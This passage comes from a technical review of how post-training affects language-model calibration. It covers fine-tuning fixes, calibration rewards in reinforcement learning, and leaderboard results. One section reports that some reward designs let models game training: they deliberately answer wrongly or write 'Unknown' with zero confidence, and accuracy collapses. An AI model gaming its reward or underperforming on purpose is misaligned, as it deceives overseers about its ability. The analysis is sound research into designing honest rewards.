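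Huang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They report that semantic entropy, the spread of a model's responses across different meanings, had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruct models, which is close to chance. The instruct models repeated the same answer whether it was right or wrong.

The figure of 0.51 appears in a passage about resampling near-certain errors, and no table gives its details. The paper's tables contain similar values only for answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, where agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3 8B. The 0.51 probably describes near-certain answers too. Correct and incorrect answers are much harder to tell apart in this group, because it excludes every answer about which the model was visibly unsure.

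Over all 22,267 factual questions, the instruct models' confidence was more informative. In the paper's main comparison, splitting answers by whether their confidence reached 0.95 gives an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77 for the five models. The spread of responses can also remain useful when a test includes every question. In Cox and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 7B, the spread had an AUROC of 0.79 for the chat model on TriviaQA.

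Huang and colleagues found that even among the near-certain answers, the model's own probability helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen. When they discarded the least confident fifth of these answers, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

Linear classifiers that read a model's internal values did better. After ten epochs of DPO, they separated right from wrong among Mistral's near-certain answers with an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.80 at layer 31, just before the last layer. These classifiers need labelled answers for training. Their success suggests that sampling fails here because the responses no longer vary, even though the model's internal values still differ between right and wrong answers.

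### Why test-time defences removed so few errors

Huang and colleagues tried five defences that leave the weights unchanged. They prompted the model to admit uncertainty, asked it to review its answer, compared several samples, and rejected answers with high entropy. The fifth, DoLa, subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from those of the last layer. None removed more than 8.3% of the near-certain errors.

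This limit applies only if a defence keeps at least 97% of the near-certain right answers. Without that condition, the prompt removed 74.8% of Qwen3 8B's near-certain errors but kept only 65.2% of its right answers. An entropy threshold removed 60.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's near-certain errors and kept 67.1% of its right answers.

The condition is strict even for a fairly good detector. Suppose its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold that keeps 97% of the right answers removes only about 13% of the errors. With GPT-4 Turbo's multiple-choice AUROC of 0.855, it would remove about 35%. A confidence signal can therefore remove few errors under this condition and still be useful for other purposes.

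Whether a looser condition makes sense depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. About 74% of Qwen3 8B's near-certain answers were right. At the rates above, the prompt would remove about 20 wrong answers and 26 right ones from every 100. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least 1.3 times as much as keeping a right one.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues repair a finished model's confidence with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the model a little further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The basic form of CFT minimises only the log loss on the right label, so the model is again trained with a proper scoring rule, this time on questions like those in the test.

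A second version, regularised CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further but can make the model overconfident again. It therefore adds a penalty for calibration error and repeats these steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer.
2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin and make it the target confidence for the top answers there.
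3. Set targets for the other options so that all the targets sum to 1.
4. Train the model to lower its log loss plus the squared difference between its probabilities and the targets.

In the invented example from the first section, 40 of the 50 answers with a confidence of 0.95 were right, so their target would be 0.80. The penalty can't replace the log loss. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but the model's accuracy was 25%, no better than random guessing.

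They justify having two versions by dividing models into two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy at which a model can still have an ECE of zero. Below that accuracy, in the calibratable regime, fine-tuning can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error has to remain. They place models that have just finished preference training in the calibratable regime and models with much more fine-tuning in the non-calibratable one.

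The regimes make most sense as a description of what a particular network can reach by fine-tuning. The boundary between them can't be a mathematical limit on top-answer confidence, because a model with any accuracy above chance can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting that accuracy. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the boundary for a given architecture.

The next table shows ECE on 2,000 test questions from the same three sources as the training questions.

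| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

CFT reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. CFT did better than temperature scaling for all four models. The comparison may understate how well temperature scaling can work, because Xiao and colleagues chose the temperature to minimise ECE rather than log loss. They also used a single temperature for questions from three sources, each of which might need a different one.

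Regularised CFT raised Tülu's accuracy on these questions from 62% to 83%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions, rose only from 78% to 80%. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the sources of the training questions.

### From multiple-choice questions to other uses

The improvement in calibration carried over to ARC-Challenge better than the gain in accuracy did. There, CFT reduced ECE from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07. Temperature scaling did about as well as CFT for Tülu and slightly better for Vicuna, but much worse for the other two models. The ARC-Challenge questions come from a different source but have the same format, in which the model picks one letter from a short list.

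Xiao and colleagues leave free-text answers to future work. They did check that CFT preserved the quality of ordinary chat responses. In one comparison with GPT-4o, a judge model preferred 22.6% of Tülu's responses after CFT, up from 21.4%, and 22.9% of Olmo 2's, down from 24.2%. These tests don't measure whether the models' confidence in such responses became better calibrated.

A correction fitted to multiple-choice answers may fall short on free text. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options but almost never when a model has to produce a name, so the correction could set confidence too high for uncertain free-text answers. The size of the calibration error also varies. In Tan and colleagues' results, Llama's uncorrected ECE was 0.107 on MMLU and 0.453 on Natural Questions, although the two figures use different measures of confidence.

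Developers have to apply the fitted temperature to the model's confidence in a complete answer, because applying it to every token the model generates can make the text incoherent. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.99 and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 2.5, the right token's probability falls to about 0.09. Correcting only the confidence in the answer leaves the text as it was, so a user who reads only the text will see no change.

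A model's confidence estimates can rank its answers well on a new task even when the estimates are too high or too low. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate their own chance of answering correctly. When they trained the largest model only on trivia, its estimates for arithmetic problems had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. After they added arithmetic and two other tasks to the training, the AUROC rose to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042.

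In such a case, a small labelled sample from the new task may be enough to correct the level of confidence. When Plaut and colleagues set abstention thresholds, 20 questions worked almost as well as half the dataset, while 10 did much worse. A threshold or a temperature is a single number, but a correction that adjusts each level of confidence separately would need more examples.

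## Changing the training objective to preserve or restore calibration

Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that most users of a chat model never see. Changing post-training itself can alter what the model writes, including its stated confidence, and can limit how much training inflates the model's probabilities. Most recent methods of this kind target stated confidence.

### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence together

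Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, and then writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

This reward is the usual RLVR reward minus a Brier penalty. A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 receives 0.99, while a wrong answer receives −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.1.

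If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted term is zero only when q equals p, so for any answer, the model earns the highest average reward by stating a confidence equal to p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. In the earlier example of indistinguishable questions, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while answering A with certainty earns 0.20 and answering B with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16.

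This optimum calibrates the model's stated confidence but not its semantic confidence. The model states 60% confidence, which matches how often A is right. But it still answers A every time, as it would under a reward for correctness alone, so its sampled answers agree completely.

### Why log loss fails in place of the Brier penalty

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem a natural replacement. Honest confidence remains the best choice for any given answer, and the average reward with honest confidence is

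p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Best average reward, Brier penalty | Best average reward, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the log score of the model's stated confidence, a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, even when the model states that confidence accurately. Whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence.

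Pretraining with log loss avoids this problem because the text determines what the model has to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses the answer its confidence is scored on, so it can choose one whose correctness is easy to predict.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a general test for this loophole. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The paper proves that honest confidence and the best available answer both maximise the average reward if and only if three conditions hold:

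- f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c at every confidence level.
- This ratio is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the ratio is always negative, reporting honest confidence is also the single best choice. A reward for correctness alone passes the weaker version of the test because it doesn't depend on confidence.

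The last condition ensures that the model can't gain reward by making deliberate mistakes. When the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its average reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and the condition on the slopes reduces the derivative to f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest near zero confidence, so if it isn't negative there, an answer that is more likely to be correct never earns less on average.

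RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a right answer at that confidence earns −1, and any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right then earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. With log loss, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. Scaling down the log term and forbidding extreme confidences solves this.

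Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing mistakes by t/(1 − t) points at a confidence threshold t. This penalty gives the same average reward as RLCR if a grader draws t at random with density 2(1 − t) and counts an answer only when its stated confidence c is above t. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c². The paper on reward functions proves that a model can't gain by misstating its confidence under any average of such threshold tests.

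### Do models find the loophole?

In the same paper, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on mathematics problems and on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed two paragraphs at random, which made a question harder if the paragraphs were relevant. The table shows accuracy.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
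|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and reduced log loss | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rewards that fail the test reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the relative loss was largest for hard questions, where an honest attempt receives the least reward. Some models learned to write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Rewarding calibration alone destroyed accuracy, because an answer that is certain to be wrong then receives as much reward as one that is certain to be right.

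A loophole in the reward doesn't always make accuracy collapse. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game in which the model could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With log loss it did so almost every time, but with the Brier penalty it made real guesses. On HotpotQA, however, their 7-billion-parameter model was still 59.5% accurate with log loss, compared with 62.1% with the Brier penalty. Reinforcement learning reinforces only behaviour that the model produces, so a model that rarely gives a deliberately wrong answer may never learn to exploit the reward.

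### RLCR applied to a base model

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs, using GRPO with no KL penalty. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to recognise when it lacked information. The HotpotQA test questions included both relevant paragraphs. The other tests covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. All the results are for stated confidence.

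| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on these | AUROC on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model's stated confidence was poor. Its ECE of 0.53 was close to the maximum of about 0.60 for an overconfident model with its accuracy, and its AUROC was barely above chance. This is consistent with the finding that base models have calibrated semantic confidence. Pretraining text rarely contains a number for how often this particular model's answers are right, so learning to predict text does little to make the model's stated confidence accurate. RLCR therefore taught the model to report its uncertainty, rather than preserving calibration it already had.

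After RLVR, the model was effectively always certain, since its ECE equaled its error rate on both sets of tests. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because its accuracy rose. On CommonsenseQA, one of the other datasets, this constant certainty looked well calibrated because about 90% of the answers were right.

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but its ECE on the other datasets was still 0.21, about half its error rate there. On these datasets, when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidences in conflicting answers often added up to more than 1. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

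Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from its prompt, which asks the model to analyse possible mistakes before it states its confidence. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

A separate classifier can do nearly as well on the training task. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. It reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, where it separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.58). Using it also requires running two large models.

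### Training the answer and the confidence separately

RLCR applies one combined reward to every token of a response, including the reasoning. Ma and colleagues expected accuracy and calibration to conflict, based on their gradient argument, so they designed DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) to train the two separately. DCPO rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the stated confidence tokens only for calibration.

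For each question, DCPO samples a group of responses and calculates the fraction that are correct. Each response's target confidence is a weighted average of this fraction and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between stated and target confidence. Group accuracy is a steadier signal than a single result, and including the response's own result encourages the model to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

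Absolute difference isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the responses to a question are right, and the target gives equal weight to that share and to whether the response itself is right. Right responses then have a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. If the model can't tell them apart, writing 0.8 every time gives an average difference of 0.20, while the calibrated value, 0.6, gives 0.24. Ma and colleagues prove that decoupled training has a calibrated optimum, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

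They compared the methods on five sets of competition mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3 8B, which was already post-trained. These figures are again for stated confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, individual results only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
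| DCPO without separate training | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR here is accuracy, though the two tied at 90.2% on the largest test, MATH-500. The largest reported gap, 8.8 points, was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The group-accuracy version avoids the bias in the example above but was less well calibrated in practice, so the reward's theoretical fault doesn't explain these results.

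Training for accuracy and calibration separately has not always helped. Damani and colleagues used the Brier penalty to train only the analysis and confidence tokens of their finished RLVR model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that RLVR, by narrowing a model's outputs, may make it a worse starting point for learning about confidence.

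Later comparisons also differ on how much RLCR lowers accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests RLCR on mathematics with Qwen3 8B, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) does so with three models. The table compares accuracy on tasks like those used in training.

| Study | Starting model | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
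|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% |

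In most cases accuracy drops by about two points or less, and the distilled Llama model is the clear exception. Ma and colleagues also report an accuracy of 60.4% for GRPO in a separate evaluation based on token probabilities, which would make the drop 3.9 points. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DCPO was no more accurate, with 64.7% on mathematics. Its ECE was lower than RLCR's on mathematics (0.122 against 0.145) but slightly higher on other subjects (0.324 against 0.312).

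### Starting models that rarely express doubt

A reward can make a model state low confidence more often only if the model already does so sometimes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even most of the wrong answers had high stated confidence.

The slope of the average reward explains why training has trouble widening this range. For the logit of a particular confidence value, the slope is

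probability of that value × (its average reward − the current average reward).

Suppose a model answers half of some set of questions correctly, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%. The slope for the logit for stating 0.5 is about 0.002. It would be about 0.05, or 25 times as large, if the model stated the two values equally often. If training samples eight responses per question, about 92% of these groups of eight would not contain a 0.5.

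When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model mostly moved probability among a few values it already used. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, which average to the success rate of 0.6. Without balancing, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, so CalibSFT selects equal numbers of responses for each target value. It trains the model on the confidence in every selected response,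 but on the reasoning and answer only in right ones, so the model doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with these mixed targets, the best single number for a question is still its true success rate. But training uses log loss on the written number, which favours reproducing the spread of targets. A model that couldn't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would write 0.8 for some and 0.3 for others at random. CalibSFT is therefore better seen as preparation for reinforcement learning, which can shift the model towards the values that score best.

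The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for five reinforcement learning methods, each with and without CalibSFT, on eight mathematics datasets and eight others.

| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics, with CalibSFT | Other subjects | Other subjects, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
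| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for every method on both sets, without reducing average accuracy. The gains were largest on unfamiliar subjects. On these subjects, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.255, lower than RLCR's 0.312, but it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Combining it with RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713. Even the best combination had an average error of 0.173 on these subjects.

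### A penalty for confidence in faulty reasoning

Lee and Lee try to improve calibration on unfamiliar tasks by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. It penalizes any difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong.

For Qwen3 8B, RL-ARC lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.17 on new tasks and from 0.16 to 0.15 on mathematics. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE on new tasks fell from 0.20 to 0.16 while AUROC stayed at 0.54, so calibration improved but discrimination did not.

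Some of the improvement may come from a general push towards lower confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state in it is

p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.6 this is about 0.48, so the reward favours underconfidence. Any positive weights have this effect unless p is 0 or 1. The bias can help when a model is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it could make a calibrated model worse.

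### Training a model to give several answers

RLCR and DCPO still favour the single most likely answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead trained Qwen3 8B to write three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over all three.

In a two-answer version of this method, the best response to the earlier group of questions would list A with a confidence of 0.6 and B with 0.4. It would earn 0.76, and the user would still see the less likely answer. The reward calibrates the confidences written beside the answers, not how often the model would give each answer if sampled repeatedly.

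Puri and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and on short programming problems. To compare it with methods that give a single answer, they measured the ECE of the confidence stated for its first answer.

| Task | RLVR, one answer | RLCR, one answer | RLCR, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
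| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

In medical diagnosis, the first answer was about as well calibrated as with ordinary RLCR, but it was right less often (43% against 55%). In programming, its accuracy rose from 27% to 48%, which explains the lower ECE. The ECE was just over 70% of the maximum for an overconfident model in both cases.

On HotpotQA, the model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its answer sets contained the right answer. The format allowed a lower total, but the totals still tended to be 1 after reinforcement learning. This resembles the problem CalibSFT addresses, because the model again had to learn from responses it rarely produced.

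### Calibrating the reward model in RLHF

RLCR needs a program or an answer key to check each answer, so it can't be used for many conversations. For RLHF, Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to improve the calibration of stated confidence by countering reward models' preference for confident wording.

PPO-M trains the reward model on data that include responses with explicit confidence scores, so that it gives higher scores to high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. PPO-C keeps the original reward model but adjusts its scores during PPO, favouring high confidence on responses whose reward is above a running average of past rewards and low confidence on those below it.

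In tests of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, PPO-M and PPO-C consistently had lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary PPO, with similar or higher accuracy.

These methods don't have RLCR's guarantee. A preference for high confidence on better responses determines which way confidence should move, but it doesn't ensure that the model writes 0.7 when it is right 70% of the time. Both methods also depend on the reward model to judge quality, so if the reward model scores a persuasive mistake highly, training can still encourage confidence in that mistake.

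### A limit on the DPO margin

Stated confidence can improve while token probabilities remain inflated. Huang and colleagues target the token probabilities with a version of DPO that limits the margin between preferred and rejected responses. Their loss is

−log σ(min(m, M)), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V).

Here m is the usual DPO margin, H is the entropy of the starting model's predictions, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling M is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls to about 1.4 when it is as uncertain as possible. Once a pair's margin reaches its ceiling, the loss for that pair is flat and training no longer pushes the two responses apart.

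They compared it with their ten-epoch run of standard DPO on Mistral 7B, again measuring confidence from token probabilities.

| Epoch | ECE, standard | ECE, bounded | Near-certain errors, standard | Near-certain errors, bounded | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.298 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% |
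| 8 | 0.391 | 0.332 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.363 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

At the eighth epoch, the bounded version made 35% fewer near-certain errors. Its ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten epochs, while its accuracy stayed the same. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, then their average confidence rose from about 0.76 to 0.84 under both methods, and the bounded version's final ECE was lower because its accuracy was higher.

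A finite margin can still leave the model nearly certain, as in the earlier example with repeated labels. With β = 0.1, even the lowest ceiling lets the odds between two responses grow by a factor of about 1.2 million. A smaller ceiling or a larger β would restrict the probabilities more, but would also limit how much the model can learn from the preferences.

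## Whether released models have regained calibration

Since the GPT-4 report, no developer appears to have published calibration results for both the base and the finished version of a flagship model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for such results in the technical reports and model cards of nine releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. They found no calibration results, even for the finished models alone, in documents that cover dozens of tests of capability and safety. They call their review, which covers releases up to about May 2026, an illustration, and they may have missed isolated cases.

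There is therefore no public evidence that any widely deployed model has regained the calibration GPT-4 lost in post-training. Most of the available figures are for stated confidence, whereas the GPT-4 report measured the probabilities the model assigned to answer options. Base models are poor at stating their confidence, so a post-trained model that does it well has learned a new skill, and its option probabilities may still be inflated.

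Outsiders can compare the calibration of open-weight base and instruct models. In all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, the instruct model with its chat template had a higher ECE than its base model on every measure of confidence.

### Honesty results in system cards

Developers do publish results on related properties. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty, along with truthfulness and not deceiving people. The tests it describes check whether a model hallucinates, accepts false premises or gives in under pressure. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all these tests. Anthropic also described Claude Opus 4.8 as more honest about what it doesn't know, according to PCWorld's *Claude Opus 4.8 is learning to say AI’s three hardest words* (2026).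 For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, according to The Next Web (2026).

A lower hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is better calibrated. A model can make fewer errors by becoming more accurate or by declining to answer more often, and still be overconfident in the answers it gives.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be very hard for AI models. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and also shows a calibration error for most of them. This error is the root mean square (RMS) gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

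A model that is always certain has an RMS error equal to its error rate, so the ratio of the two helps to separate calibration from accuracy. (An overconfident model's RMS error, unlike its ECE, can exceed its error rate.) The table gives this ratio for models from several developers. The figures for the first four models come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's results as of 18 February 2026. The results for o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b cover only the questions without images.

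| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 0.83 | 90% |
| o3-mini | April 2025 | 13.4% | 0.80 | 92% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 18.1% | 0.57 | 70% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3% | 0.34 | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | February 2026 | 5.7% | 0.83 | 88% |
| GLM 4.5 | February 2026 | 8.3% | 0.79 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | February 2026 | 15.5% | 0.76 | 90% |
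| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 0.67 | 89% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 0.49 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9% | 0.50 | 92% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is far lower than o1's, but only because Gemini is more accurate. For both models, the calibration error is about 90% of what it would be if the model were always certain. That ratio is lower for GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so their confidence is somewhat less inflated.

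The leaders' scores over time show the same effect. In August 2025, the highest-ranked model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right on 25.3% of the questions, with a calibration error of 0.50. In late November 2026, the highest-ranked model was right on 54.8%, with a calibration error of 0.39. Calibration error fell proportionally less than the error rate, so the ratio of calibration error to error rate rose from 67% to 86%.

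As accuracy rises further, calibration error will become less informative. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of questions correctly on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions from September 2026. Even if it were certain of every answer, its calibration error there would be only 0.20.

### Did o3 know which answers were wrong?

o3 has the lowest ratio in the table, and Han and colleagues checked whether this reflected real knowledge of uncertainty. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. This gave o3 a calibration error of 0.36, not significantly worse than the 0.34 it got with its own stated confidence. For the other three models, stated confidence gave a much higher calibration error than random numbers did.

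o3's stated confidence on HLE was spread almost evenly over the whole range, and Han and colleagues saw no clear relation between confidence and accuracy. Its average confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1. On a test where most answers are wrong, lower confidence reduces calibration error even if the model is no better at identifying which answers are wrong.

On the easy problems of GSM8K, the same habit made o3 underconfident. It was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 0.24. o1 nearly always stated 100%, and its error was 0.04. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's error fell to 0.09, although it didn't give the explanations.

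The models' average confidence was lower on the harder test, but the drop was much too small. From GSM8K to HLE, it fell by 29 points for o3, 22 for o4-mini and 7 for o1, while accuracy fell by 76 to 88 points.

One model on the November 2026 leaderboard does clearly better than random confidence would. It ranked second, with an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 0.20. If confidence is uniformly random and accuracy is a, the RMS error should be

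√(1/12 + (a − 0.5)²),

which is 0.29 here. Han and colleagues' random baselines are 0.04 to 0.06 below this formula, but 0.20 is lower even after allowing for that. None of the other 52 entries with a calibration error clearly beats the random baseline.

Even this result doesn't establish that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 66.5% confidence would also have a calibration error of 0.20. The leaderboard gives no AUROC or Brier score, either of which would help distinguish the two cases.

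### How the choice of questions affects calibration error

Part of the overconfidence on HLE comes from how its creators chose the questions. They accepted a short-answer question for review only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, and 30 of them are wrong. On a test that keeps only those 30 questions, the model would have 70% confidence and 0% accuracy.

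This effect is strongest for the models used to screen the questions, and weaker for later models that make different mistakes. It could make newer models look better calibrated even if their confidence on ordinary questions has not changed. Forecasts of future events would avoid the problem, because nobody can select those questions by whether a model got them wrong.

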